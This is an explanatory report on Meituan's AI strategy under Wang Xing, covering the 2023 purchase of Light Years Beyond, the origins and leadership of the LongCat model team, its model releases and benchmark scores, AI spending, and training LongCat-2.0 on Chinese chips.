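# Meituan's AI strategy under Wang Xing and the origins of the LongCat team

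## How Meituan came to build its own language models, 2023 to 2025

Meituan is a Chinese technology company best known for delivering restaurant meals. Wang Xing founded it in Beijing in 2010 and is still its chairman and chief executive. Its apps also sell hotel rooms, travel, groceries for quick delivery, and vouchers for restaurants and other local services. Revenue in 2025 was 364.9 billion yuan. Most of the company's revenue comes from core local commerce, the segment that includes food delivery, in-store services, hotels and travel. In 2024 that segment brought in 250.2 billion of a total 337.6 billion yuan, according to cls.cn's *Wang Xing*, a news report on the annual results. About 770 million people bought something through Meituan that year, and 14.5 million merchants were active on it.

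Since 2023 Meituan has also been building large language models. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. After enough training it can answer questions, write code and use software tools, and developers usually price its use by the token. Meituan's first public model was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set during training) and run it under a licence. It was also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so costs far less to run than if it used them all. The company wants such models to work as AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps by calling tools, for example to search for restaurants and then place an order. Both the models and the team that builds them are called LongCat.

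In 2023, Meituan bought a start-up that a Meituan co-founder had set up, and separately formed its own model-building group. LongCat came out of the in-house group.

### Light Years Beyond

Wang Huiwen, Meituan's co-founder, left his executive post in 2020 but stayed on the board. In February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he said he had put $50 million into a new AI venture (Lu and Lv, 2023, *China's Meituan Buys Co-Founder's AI Startup for USD285 Million*). The company was Guangnian Zhiwai, or Light Years Beyond, which Meituan's English documents shorten to Light Year. *Meituan Enters Open-Source AI Race With LongCat Model* (Caixin Global, 2025) later described its aim as building "China's OpenAI".

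Meituan's *Connected Transactions in Relation to the Acquisition of the Entire Interest* (2023), filed with the Hong Kong exchange on 29 June, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In April, Light Years Beyond had completed what the filing calls an acquisition of OneFlow, a small developer of language models that lost about 19 million yuan in 2022, but held only 46.5% of it. Yuan Jinhui and a partnership he largely owned kept the rest.

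The start-up then raised money from outside investors. Wang Xing personally backed his co-founder with $5 million in May 2023 through Qimai, an investment company he wholly owns. HongShan, a fund controlled by another Meituan director, Neil Shen, invested $28 million. Together, outside investors held about 23% of the offshore company, and Meituan soon paid them $233.7 million for that stake. If they had invested the same amount, the start-up was valued at about $1 billion three months after its founder announced it.

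In late June Wang Huiwen resigned from Meituan's board because of his health. Four days later Meituan announced it was buying his company, as TechNode's *Meituan purchases co-founder’s AI firm Light Year* (2023) noted. The price was $233.7 million in cash for the outside investors, 366.9 million yuan (about $50 million) of convertible debt that Meituan took on, and one yuan for Wang Huiwen's Chinese holding company. He received nothing for his 76.7% of the offshore company.

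News reports put the deal at up to $285 million, about as much as Light Years Beyond held in net cash. Meituan told the exchange that the two sides had set the price with reference to that cash, and Qimai and HongShan got back exactly what they had paid in. Meituan therefore acquired some 70 employees, the OneFlow stake and whatever software existed for close to nothing. The terms look more like an orderly rescue of a start-up that had lost its founder than the purchase of a proven technology, though Meituan may well have wanted the engineers too.

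Meituan said in the filing that the deal would give it "leading AGI technology and talents", make it more competitive in AI and let it better serve its mission of helping people "eat better, live better". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Meituan named no planned model or product in the filing and did not explain how it would use one. Wang Xing and Shen had a personal interest on the selling side and abstained from the board vote. Under the exchange's rules, the deal was too small to need the approval of independent shareholders.

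*Meituan Buys Co-Founder’s Months-Old AI Startup for $234 Million* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Caixin Global, treated the purchase of Light Years Beyond as Meituan's entry into the Chinese race to build services like ChatGPT. TMTPost's *Meituan Buys its Co-founder Wang Huiwen’s AI Venture Light Year* (2023) added that the start-up would keep working on large language models. From these reports, one would expect Meituan's later models to come from Light Years Beyond.

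### The group inside the company

Later reporting gives a different origin. A 2026 Reuters story, published in The Standard as *China’s Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, dates the LongCat team to 2023 and does not mention the start-up. Wang Xing has said that Meituan began investing heavily in computing hardware and AI staff in early 2023, according to *美团每年砸百亿做AI，王兴不想只做外卖生意* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. If he is right, the spending began before the June purchase. Neither article gives the month the team was founded, so it could have been formed before or after the deal.

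Light Years Beyond appears to have become part of GN06, a separate unit that makes AI applications. Huxiu reports that GN06 came from the start-up and an unnamed "early AI team", and lists LongCat as a different team that builds the underlying models. KrASIA's *Meituan hires top talent Pan Xin as it doubles down on AI* gives a simpler account, saying that the Light Years Beyond team now operates under the name GN06. KrASIA's *Meituan co-founder returns to lead company’s AI ambitions* cites an unnamed source close to Meituan who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that GN06 reported directly to Wang Huiwen after his return and worked separately from the company's existing large-model teams. These accounts all come from press reports, and Meituan's 2023 filing covers the purchase but does not establish where the staff went afterwards.

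There is no public evidence that people or technology moved from the start-up to LongCat before the first release, so any claim that LongCat was a product of the 2023 acquisition is a guess. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) lists neither Wang Huiwen nor Yuan Jinhui as a contributor. Meituan had praised the start-up's team for its experience in developing a deep-learning framework, the software on which engineers build and train neural networks. The report's long description of LongCat's training system mentions tools from PyTorch, the most widely used such framework, but not OneFlow. This is weak evidence against a link, since a list of names does not show where anyone worked before, and engineers from the start-up's team of 70 could have moved without being reported in the press.

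Little is known about the in-house models that came before the first release. The name LongCat was in public use by 21 March 2025, when Wang Xing mentioned it on a call with investors about Meituan's 2024 results. According to cls.cn, he said that the LongCat interface's share of usage had risen from 10% at the start of 2024 to 68%. It is unclear from the report what the percentage is a share of, but the context suggests model use inside Meituan, where product teams could also choose models from other companies. If so, an in-house model was already in service by the beginning of 2024, possibly under another name, and within about fifteen months it had overtaken outside models among Meituan's own developers.

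Dolphin Research's minutes of the same call, *Meituan (Minutes)* (2025), record that Meituan combined LongCat with outside models in staff tools for coding, meetings and documents, and that it had built a customer-service agent on its own model. Management also said that a 2024 reorganisation of core local commerce had made model development more efficient, which suggests that the work was closely tied to the main business. Wang Xing rated LongCat as comparable to China's top models, but neither account of the call includes a size, design or test score that outsiders could use to check his claim. According to the technical report, the team had prepared by testing one of its design ideas on experimental models with 16, 20 and 193 billion parameters. It is unknown whether Meituan's staff ever used any of these models.

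### LongCat-Flash

On 1 September 2025 Meituan released LongCat-Flash-Chat on its own website and on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. The chat model had no "thinking" mode, so it answered without first writing out a long chain of reasoning.

LongCat-Flash has 560 billion parameters but uses only 18.6 to 31.3 billion of them for any one token, with an average of 27 billion, or 4.8%. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, the number varies because each layer contains both 512 "experts", small sub-networks that do real computation, and 256 dummies that return their input unchanged without any computation. For each token, a component called the router picks twelve from the whole pool. It can send an easily predicted token mostly to dummies and a harder one to more of the real experts. Without correction, the model tends to underuse the dummies,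 so during training a controller keeps adjusting the router's scores until an average token gets eight real experts.

A low share is normal for this type of model. DeepSeek-V3.1, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, used 37 billion of 671 billion parameters (5.5%), and Kimi-K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, used 32 billion of about 1,040 billion (3.1%). The running cost depends more on the absolute number, because the computation for each token grows roughly with the parameters in use, and LongCat-Flash used the fewest of the three.

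This suits a company with Meituan's traffic. All 560 billion parameters have to sit in the memory of expensive chips, even though each token uses few of them, and the smallest unit the team deployed had 16 Nvidia H800 processors. That hardware would be a poor bargain for a company with a handful of users, but it is a good one when requests arrive all day, because thousands of customers share the same chips and each adds only the small cost of running the active parameters. Each request also has to be cheap, because it may lead to the sale of only a single lunch.

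The LongCat team puts the cost at $0.70 per million output tokens, assuming that an H800 chip costs $2 an hour. At that rate, a 500-token reply costs about a thirtieth of a US cent. Meituan's busiest day of 2024 brought 98 million instant-delivery orders, according to cls.cn. One such reply for every order would have cost about $34,000, excluding the cost of processing the customers' messages. The $0.70 figure is for a speed of about 100 tokens per second for each user. When the team ran the model at 35 tokens per second, which is still faster than people read, each chip produced nearly five times as much text, lowering the cost to about $0.15 per million tokens. The team wants the higher speed for agents, which issue many short commands to tools while the customer waits.

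Training took less than 30 days and covered more than 20 trillion tokens, on "tens of thousands" of chips whose maker the report does not name. The team first trained a 14-layer network, then stacked two copies of it as the starting point for the full 28-layer model. The system recovered from all 20 hardware or software faults during training without human help. Later stages added more mathematics and code and increased the amount of text the model can handle at once to 128,000 tokens. For agent work, the team generated practice tasks from 80,000 mock tools, with simulated users who were reluctant to volunteer information.

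The team itself ran most of the comparisons with other models and switched off any thinking modes. The scores below are percentages from September 2025, and all of these models have since had successors.

| Test | LongCat-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi-K2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, telecom (customer service with tools) | 73.7 | 38.5 | 67.5 | 46.2 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 71.3 | 64.9 | 70.8 | 80.0 |
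| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 60.4 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| VitaBench (everyday-service tasks) | 24.3 | 20.3 | 18.2 | 23.0 |

LongCat-Flash trailed all three rivals on the bug-fixing test, though the DeepSeek and Claude figures come from other public reports. The results partly support Meituan's claim that the model excelled at agent tasks. Its lead on τ²-Bench comes from the telecom section. In the retail section, which is closer to Meituan's business, Claude Sonnet 4, from the American company Anthropic, was almost nine points ahead.

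The VitaBench result should be read with more caution, because Meituan built the benchmark from its own business scenarios and LongCat-Flash won by only 1.3 points. The low scores are more informative than the ranking. A typical task offered more than 30 tools and took over 60 rounds of interaction, and even the best model in the comparison failed about three-quarters of the time.

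## What Wang Xing says AI is for, and what Meituan spends on it

Wang Xing first set out a public AI strategy on 21 March 2025, about six months before LongCat-Flash, on the call with investors about the 2024 results. He said on the call that securing enough GPUs, the chips that train and run large models, had been a top priority during 2024. Meituan had already been spending on AI for two years. The main evidence of Wang's earlier views is how he spent money, such as the $5 million he put into Light Years Beyond in 2023. A month before the call, TechNode's *Meituan doubles down on AI in 2025 strategic plan* (2025) relayed a Chinese press report, based on unnamed insiders, that the company's internal plan for the year heavily emphasized AI.

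Dolphin Research's minutes show that Wang outlined all three parts of the strategy in an answer on 21 March. KrASIA's *Meituan’s next act* (2025) says this was the first time he had outlined it. A later KrASIA article instead places it on the "first-quarter earnings call", which would normally mean the 26 May call about first-quarter results. Meituan gave progress updates on the May call, according to iTiger's *Meituan Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025), including that AI now generated 52% of the company's new code, up from about 27% in March.

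### Three parts and an offensive

Wang called the first part AI at Work. It means using AI in the daily jobs of Meituan's more than 400,000 employees and in running the business, so that people get more done. It includes tools for coding and documents, as well as software that answers customer complaints and helps sales staff keep merchants' details up to date.

AI in Products covers what customers, merchants and couriers use. Wang wanted to upgrade existing services and create "AI-native" ones, designed around a model from the start. Building LLM covers developing Meituan's own large language model, including buying chips for it. Wang presented the model as support for the other two parts.

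Wang described the strategy as offence, not defence. An analyst had asked about the risk that AI would change how people reach services. Customers now order lunch through Meituan's app, but if they asked another company's AI assistant to order it instead, Meituan could become an interchangeable supplier behind that assistant. Wang replied, according to KrASIA, that "the only meaningful strategy is to not try defending the old ways". Offence therefore meant rebuilding Meituan's own services before someone else made them obsolete, rather than protecting the app as it is. It did not commit the company to selling AI. Some staff were less sure that this rebuilding was happening. One told 36Kr that most of the new AI features had made no real difference yet and that teams were building them "to stay relevant".

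Accounts of the call also differ on how much Meituan has invested in GPUs. In cls.cn's machine-translated report, Wang says "billions of dollars", but in Chinese-language reports he says billions of yuan, about a seventh as much. The yuan version is almost certainly right, since it fits the spending figures that Meituan's managers gave later.

### Limits on the offensive in 2026

On 26 March 2026, presenting a net loss of 23.4 billion yuan for 2025, Wang repeated that offence was the only sensible strategy. He added that Meituan would not "rush to try to become one of the token factories", according to Zhang's *Meituan Founder Vows AI Offensive After China’s Delivery Price War* and a machine-generated transcript from 業績會第一現場's *美團2025Q4及全年業績直播*. By "token factory" he meant a company whose business is selling raw model output. KrASIA's *Meituan’s overseas push steadies investors despite second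 consecutive loss* took the remark as a reference to Alibaba, which had just created a business group called Alibaba Token Hub.

Wang next spoke about AI at the annual shareholders' meeting in Hong Kong on 26 June. Meituan's shares had fallen below their issue price, and one shareholder told him that many investors feared large, aggressive AI spending would hurt the core business. According to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of Meituan annual shareholder meeting* (2026), Wang replied that the shift to AI was not optional for any company, but that Meituan would not make "reckless investments beyond our financial capacity". He also conceded that AI in Meituan's products had not yet produced "the most explosive results".

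On the second-quarter results call on 28 August, Wang said more firmly than before that Meituan would not become a token factory. He said its models and AI products would support the main business by improving the experience of users and merchants and the company's own efficiency. The Beijing News reporter 秦 (2026) quotes the remark in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* and also notes that outside developers can use Meituan's newest model through a programming interface. Wang was therefore ruling out a business model rather than outside access to LongCat.

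On 27 November, Wang told investors that AI-related capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres) would be lower in 2027 than in 2026. His reason was that orders placed in 2026 had already secured some of the computing Meituan would need later. Huxiu reports that return on investment would guide further spending, and that management expected savings in research, customer service and operations to gradually offset the added costs.

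In March 2025 Wang planned to expand spending on GPUs, but twenty months later he forecast a cut. Wallstreetcn's *美团王兴再谈AI投资 称不超财务能力盲目投入* (2026) interpreted his June remarks as a shift from early bets and technical trials towards getting more from each yuan. Research and development spending lends this interpretation some support. Calculated from the company's reported numbers, it rose by roughly 20% in the first half of 2026 but by only 11.3% in the third quarter, when revenue grew almost twice as fast.

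There is also a good case that the policy is the same one at a later stage. The March 2025 strategy already had the model serve the main business, and on that same call management promised to assess returns carefully for every new venture. Chips bought in 2026 will still be working in 2027, so Meituan can spend less on hardware and still have more of it running. Meituan also kept training large models. It released LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 30 June, a day after Wallstreetcn concluded that the company was staying out of the race to build such models.

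Wang's purpose for AI has hardly changed, but his attitude to the budget has. In 2025 he spoke of securing ever more chips, and by the middle of 2026 he was telling worried shareholders that cash flow limited spending. The lower forecast for 2027 is weak evidence of a deeper change, partly because Wang gave no figure. Meituan also owns some computing capacity and buys AI use from outside providers, as he said in June. If it rents more in 2027, its capital expenditure will fall even if its total AI bill does not.

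### What the figures count

Wang Puzhong, who heads core local commerce, has said that Meituan spends more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) a year on AI and that hardware such as GPUs is an important part of this. Huxiu quotes him without giving a date or occasion. This is the only known overall figure for Meituan's AI spending from a senior manager, and the other available figures measure different things.

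| Company | Period | Billion yuan | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | A year, undated | More than 10 | AI, including chips |
| Meituan | 2025 | 26.0 | All research and development |
| Meituan | January to September 2026 | 22.4 | All research and development |
| Meituan | Third quarter of 2026 | 7.7 | All research and development, 6.7% of revenue of 115.6 billion |
| ByteDance | 2026 | 200 | Budget for AI infrastructure, raised from 160 billion in May |
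| Alibaba and Tencent, each | January to September 2026 | More than 200 | Capital expenditure plus research and development |

A company charges research and development against profit as it spends the money. At Meituan, this expense includes the cost of engineers who work on delivery software, drones and much else besides language models. Capital expenditure reduces profit more gradually. If a company pays 5 billion yuan for chips and expects them to last five years, it records 5 billion in capital expenditure in the first year but charges only 1 billion a year against profit as depreciation. "AI spending" has no accounting definition, so managers can decide what to include in it.

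The categories also overlap. Research and development spending can include depreciation on chips that researchers use, so adding it to capital expenditure, as in the Alibaba and Tencent figures, may count some chips twice over the years. Those totals also include warehouses, offices and research unrelated to AI. The roughly twentyfold gap between Alibaba and Meituan in the table is therefore not an exact comparison of their AI spending. The gap with ByteDance is easier to interpret because ByteDance's budget is specifically for AI infrastructure. That budget is about twenty times Meituan's stated minimum for all AI spending.

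On 26 March 2026, Wang Xing said that Meituan had "probably" made the largest investment in AI of any Chinese company, leaving aside cloud companies. Cloud companies rent computing and software to other businesses over the internet. They include ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, so the exception excludes the biggest spenders. Among the remaining companies, Huxiu names Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, as another that puts AI into its own products before trying to sell it. Wang gave no figure for Xiaomi or any other company. Meituan spends more than 10 billion yuan a year on AI and could well lead this smaller group, but the claim is unproven.

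In 2025 Alibaba and JD.com used subsidies to compete with Meituan for food-delivery customers, and Meituan's core local commerce business went from an operating profit of 52.4 billion yuan to a loss of 6.9 billion. Zhang reports that Meituan's sales and marketing costs rose by 61% to 102.9 billion yuan. That increase of about 39 billion was nearly four times the minimum that Wang Puzhong gave for a year of AI spending. The price war hurt Meituan's finances far more than its spending on models did, and it also used up the profit that would otherwise have paid for them. According to KrASIA, Meituan responded by prioritizing the training of its foundation models and scaling back its experiments with separate consumer apps.

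It is unclear whether Wang thinks AI has strained Meituan's finances. In the machine transcript of the March 2026 call, he says the investment "hasn't obviously had an impact" on the balance sheet and cash flow. Dolphin Research's *Meituan (Trans)* (2026) has him saying it "clearly affected" both. The difference could come from one misheard word. Dolphin Research's version fits the context better, since Wang then said Meituan would remain committed to its own model, which sounds like something he would say after admitting a financial impact. Meituan still held 166.8 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, so it was in no danger of running out of money for chips.

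### Why build a model instead of renting one?

Cost is the most obvious argument for Meituan running its own models. A company that rents a model pays for every token, including the supplier's profit, whereas on its own chips each further request costs little, an advantage at Meituan's volume of orders. In February and March 2026, Meituan ran a campaign to get all its staff using AI, and the bill passed 10 million yuan a day, Wang Puzhong said in a speech reported in Yicai's *曾经日耗千万“养虾”，王莆中聊美团AI应用四阶段* (2026). At that rate, a full year would cost about 3.7 billion yuan. It is unclear how much of the bill was for outside models.

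But Meituan doesn't need to train its own model to make requests cheap. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI all publish open-weight models, and Meituan could run one of those on its own chips without paying for training. Wang said in March 2026 that LongCat was still "catching up with those open source models". On cost alone, Meituan had a much stronger reason to own chips than to train its own model.

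Control is a better reason for Meituan to build its own models. The developer of an open-weight model can stop publishing new versions or design them for hardware that Meituan cannot easily buy, though nobody can withdraw a version Meituan has already downloaded. An in-house team can build for the chips it expects to have. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips, and 王 argues in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* that not depending on a single foreign supplier gives the company some room to manage its costs. On the August call, Wang Xing also described training and running models on Chinese hardware as a long-term advantage, according to Zhitong Finance's *Meituan (03690) Wang Xing* (2026).

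Wang emphasises private data most. Meituan holds merchants' locations and menus, live information about how busy they are, and years of customer reviews. In March 2026 he argued that Meituan must be able to build its own model to understand the physical world precisely from that data. He gave the example of a customer in Wangjing, in north-eastern Beijing, who wants to meet a friend from Zhongguancun, in the west of the city, for lunch. They have two hours and want good spicy food somewhere in between, with easy parking. A useful answer depends on maps, traffic and whether the restaurant has a free table.

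The example shows why the data is valuable, but it is a less convincing argument for training a model. Whether a table is free at noon changes by the minute, so any model has to look it up, and an outside model with access to the same database could do that too. Training on Meituan's records might still teach a model what customers mean by vague requests and which tool to use next. But Meituan could get some of that benefit by further training an open-weight model on its own computers, without sharing the data.

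The strongest reason for Meituan to build its own model is to avoid depending on rivals. Alibaba and ByteDance both sell AI models. Alibaba also competes with Meituan in food delivery, and ByteDance competes with it in restaurant vouchers through Douyin, its video app. If Meituan rented a model from either, it would help fund a competitor that could later raise the price or keep its best model for itself. Meituan can use independent developers' models for now, but it cannot be sure that those developers will stay independent or keep publishing their models. If they don't, having LongCat limits the damage, even if it is usually a little behind the best models.

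The main objection, which Huxiu raises, is that Meituan has no public cloud business to share the depreciation on its chips, so cash from local services has to cover all of its AI capital expenditure. Alibaba can rent spare chips to other companies. Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive expected annual recurring revenue from AI models and services to reach 10 billion yuan in June 2026, about what Meituan says it spends on AI in a year. Meituan can use its chips to train models during quiet hours, but it has no outside customers on that scale to help pay for the chips. Its spending makes sense only if AI saves money inside the company or brings in more orders. Wang expects the savings to cover the extra costs only over the medium to long term.

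### Stakes in other AI companies

Meituan has also invested in companies that compete with LongCat. It owns about 3.9% of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and it invested in an early funding round of Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. It also has stakes in the chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX. Chief financial officer Chen Shaohui told shareholders that Meituan's shares in these and other technology companies, including the carmaker Li Auto and the robot maker Unitree, had a book value of more than 65 billion yuan in June 2026. Selling all of these shares at that value would pay for about six years of AI spending at 10 billion yuan a year.

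DoNews's *从科技投资布局，看美团的AI机会* (2026), a column on these investments, argues that Meituan is both building AI and investing in it, and that its stakes in Zhipu and Moonshot give it priority access to their technology. Meituan's Tabbit web browser does run on Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi, alongside Meituan's own LongCat. But Tabbit also runs on DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek had long refused outside investors, so Meituan evidently does not need shares in a company to use its technology. A 3.9% holding would also give it little power over Zhipu.

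Wang told shareholders in June that Meituan invests partly to understand the newest developments and see which might combine well with its own business. Chen focused more on the money, and said the company would consider selling some of its listed shares once it was allowed to. Selling the Zhipu shares would be odd if Meituan thought it needed them to get good models. The stakes look more like a hedge, because Meituan gains if an outside developer pulls ahead of LongCat, and it can spend the proceeds on its own computing.

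## Who runs the LongCat team and what it has built

LongCat is the Meituan team that builds foundation models, the general-purpose models that other teams use as the basis for their products. Press reports describe four other AI units at Meituan. The table is based on those reports, mainly a November 2026 article in Huxiu. "Multimodal" models handle images, sound or video as well as text.

| Unit | Reported task | Reported head |
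|---|---|---|
| LongCat | Foundation models, including multimodal and agent models | Cai Xunliang |
| GN06 | AI creation tools, companionship apps, agents and the Tabbit browser | None named |
| Multimodal innovation | New multimodal applications, including the LongCat app | Pan Xin |
| AI to B | AI for business customers | None named |
| AI Transformation | Putting AI to work across core local commerce | Mu Yao |

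GN06 has a few dozen staff and no link to delivery, travel or Meituan's other main businesses, according to 网易's *成立AI新部门、Tabbit狂飙，美团能否挤上AI牌桌？* (2026), an article by the technology outlet Tech Planet. Its earlier products were Miaoshua, which generates images and video, and Wow, a companionship app. GN06 began work on Tabbit in September 2025 and released version 1.0 in June 2026, after 100 days of public testing. Liu Jiong, who had led applications at Light Years Beyond, moved in November 2025 to report to Li Shubin, the head of Meituan's platform. It is unclear who runs GN06 now.

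Meituan set up its AI Transformation department in June 2026, with the same rank as the food-delivery department. The company chose Mu Yao, a business manager rather than an engineer, to lead it. He used to run Dianping, Meituan's restaurant-review app, and now reports to Wang Puzhong, the head of core local commerce. According to NetEase (网易), the teams that build models and experiment with AI products report to Li Shubin. LongCat's developers therefore answer to a different executive from the people who have to find uses for it.

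### The reported leaders

Huxiu names Cai Xunliang as head of LongCat without giving a source, but Meituan's own papers support the claim. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (Ma, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists "Xunliang Cai" among the three people it marks as the image project's leader and sponsors. He is also listed as a contributor to the team's reasoning and speech models, as one would expect if he were responsible for all of them.

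Pei Peng reportedly heads foundation models on the LongCat team. He worked for Microsoft in China and the United States from 2007 to 2016, then on Google's search engine, according to *美团LongCat团队基础模型负责人裴鹏即将离职* (申妈的朋友圈, 2026). In 2023 he joined Meituan's Computing and Intelligence Platform department, where he led pre-training for its foundation-model team. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text.

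Another leader, Wang Jingang, came from Meituan's earlier research. Tech Buzz China's *WANG Jingang (王金刚)* (2026), a profile that draws on Beijing Daily, describes him as technology director and one of LongCat's development leads since 2023. He previously worked on making models smaller and on Meituan's knowledge graph, a database of how local businesses and services relate to one another. Neither his background nor Pei's includes Light Years Beyond, which adds to the evidence that LongCat originated within Meituan.

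*传美团LongCat通用Agent团队负责人顾奇将离职创业* (杨, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Gu Qi led the general agent team and the January 2026 reasoning model. He also handled part of post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. He previously worked on language models at Ant Group and ByteDance.

Pan Xin's appointment is somewhat better supported, because several sources confirmed it to the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Pan was a researcher at Google DeepMind and later held senior AI posts at Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance. According to a summary line in KrASIA's translation of the story, he will lead the LongCat app "and large model", but the article itself mentions only multimodal innovation and several applications. Huxiu also lists his group separately from LongCat, so he probably runs products that carry the LongCat name rather than the main model.

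These job titles partly overlap. 时代周报's *美团方面否认LongCat模型负责人离职传言* (2026) puts Pei in charge of language, multimodal and agent models, which covers Gu's area and most of Cai's. Gu may have reported to Pei, and Pei to Cai, but this is a guess based on their titles.

### Two reported departures

On 24 July 2026, the online account 申妈的朋友圈 cited an unnamed insider as saying that Pei was about to leave. Three days later, Meituan told 时代周报 that this was untrue.

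On 28 August the same account reported that Gu was leaving to start a company that would build multimodal models, and that he was already talking to venture capital investors. 杨 and 信報's *美團大模型通用Agent負責人將離職* repeated the story the same day, but neither article had its own source or a comment from Gu or Meituan.

An opinion column, 超聚焦's *美团AI，花大钱办小事* (2026), then added a third name, the engineer Su Hui, and asked whether the team was collapsing, starting with its leaders. The three men worked on pre-training, post-training and agents, so losing all of them would hurt the team. However, the column offers no new evidence and omits Meituan's denial about Pei.

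As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that any of the three has left. The July denial would still have been true if Pei left afterwards. The report about Gu is more specific, and Meituan has not publicly contradicted it, but it comes from the same account that published the Pei story, which the company rejected. The November release of LongCat-2.5 doesn't show whether Pei or Gu has left, because the team could have done much of the work before September.

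### What the contributor lists show

The technical reports are more direct evidence about staff, because the team writes them. They list contributors, with an asterisk beside anyone who has left the team. Ma and colleagues list 12 main contributors to the image model and 22 people who helped part-time. Seven of the 34 have an asterisk.

The table gives a sample of names from three other reports with longer author lists: *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (Wang, Bayan and colleagues, 2025) and *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026).

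| Report | Date | Names counted | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning model | September 2025 | 74 | 1 |
| Speech and vision model | November 2025 | 96 | 2 |
| Image model (whole list) | December 2025 | 34 | 7 |
| Second reasoning model | January 2026 | 80 | 1 |

Few people seem to have left the groups working on the larger models by January 2026. At least 26 names, including Cai, Pei and Gu, appear in both reasoning reports and have no asterisk in the second. Su Hui's name also has no asterisk in January.

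The higher share in the image report is harder to interpret. An asterisk means that someone left the team, which could be a resignation, a move elsewhere in Meituan or the end of an internship. In a group this small, a few departures change the share a lot. The lists also don't show how big LongCat is, since the same people work on several models and the lists don't separate full-time staff from occasional helpers. The rumours about Pei and Gu began six months after the latest of these reports, so the lists can't confirm or rule them out.

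### Reasoning, speech, images and video

The LongCat team released 12 models between September 2025 and June 2026, according to NetEase. Meituan's LongCat page on Hugging Face listed 19 in April, but that total includes compressed copies and other variants as separate models.

LongCat-Flash-Thinking, the first successor to the LongCat-Flash chat model, came out the same month and added a thinking mode. The team followed it with LongCat-Flash-Omni for speech and vision, LongCat-Image for generating pictures, and a second reasoning model in January. Its video model produces clips at 30 frames a second "within minutes", according to Meituan's *LongCat-Video* model card.

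In September 2026 the team described a system that writes long research reports. It first plans which evidence each section will need. Several "researchers", each an AI model with its own section, then work in parallel before "editors" revise the whole draft. It scored 55.25 on DeepResearchBench, a test of such reports. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) cautions that people still need to check the facts and that the results don't show which stages of training helped.

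### LongCat-2.0

Meituan released the parameters of LongCat-2.0 on 6 July 2026, six days after announcing the model. It uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3%, for each token. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* (2026), reports more than 35 trillion training tokens, though 王 gives 30 trillion. By the card's figure, LongCat-2.0 needed about three times as much training computation as LongCat-Flash, because it has nearly twice as many active parameters and was trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

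LongCat-2.0 can handle a million tokens at once, about eight times as many as its predecessor. An ordinary model compares every new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a great deal of computation in a long text. LongCat-2.0 instead has an "indexer" that picks out the earlier tokens likely to matter. Because picking from a million tokens is itself slow, the team made the indexer search promising blocks of text first and use each selection for two neighbouring layers of the network. The team also arranged the work so that the chip reads adjacent stretches of memory, which is faster than fetching scattered items.

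In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 came close to some American rivals on coding but was further behind on science. It scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests work on real software, compared with the 58.6% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.5 and the 69.2% Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 88.9%, below all five rivals in the model card's table. Many of the rivals' scores come from their developers' own reports, and different test set-ups can easily produce gaps of a point or two.

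### Training on Chinese chips

Meituan said it trained and ran LongCat-2.0 entirely on a cluster of about 50,000 Chinese-made chips, and that no one had done this before with a model of over a trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model of similar scale, used Chinese chips only to answer users' requests, according to *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026).

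Training a model is harder than running a finished one because all the chips in the cluster depend on one another. A company can run a finished model on many separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working. During training, each chip works on part of the problem, and all of them must combine their results before the next step. One slow chip can hold up thousands, and an undetected calculation error can spread through the model. 王 considers coordination and error recovery the main obstacles for clusters of more than 10,000 chips. According to the model card, the training run took "millions of accelerator-days" (chips multiplied by days), and the team never had to go back to an earlier saved version. Two million accelerator-days, for example, would be 50,000 chips running for 40 days.

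Memory was another constraint. 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026), which covers LongCat-2.5, a later model of the same size, reports that each chip has less than 80 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, 1.6 trillion parameters take up 3,200 gigabytes, so storing them requires more than 40 chips. Training needs several times more memory. The chips therefore have to keep passing pieces of the model to one another, and the connections between them can become the bottleneck.

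Meituan's chips sit in "superpods", groups with very fast internal connections. For LongCat-2.5 the team divided the work so that most of the traffic stayed inside a superpod. In one test on long texts, each chip got through 86% more work than with a standard method. Both methods used the same hardware, so the test can't show how the chips compare with Nvidia's.

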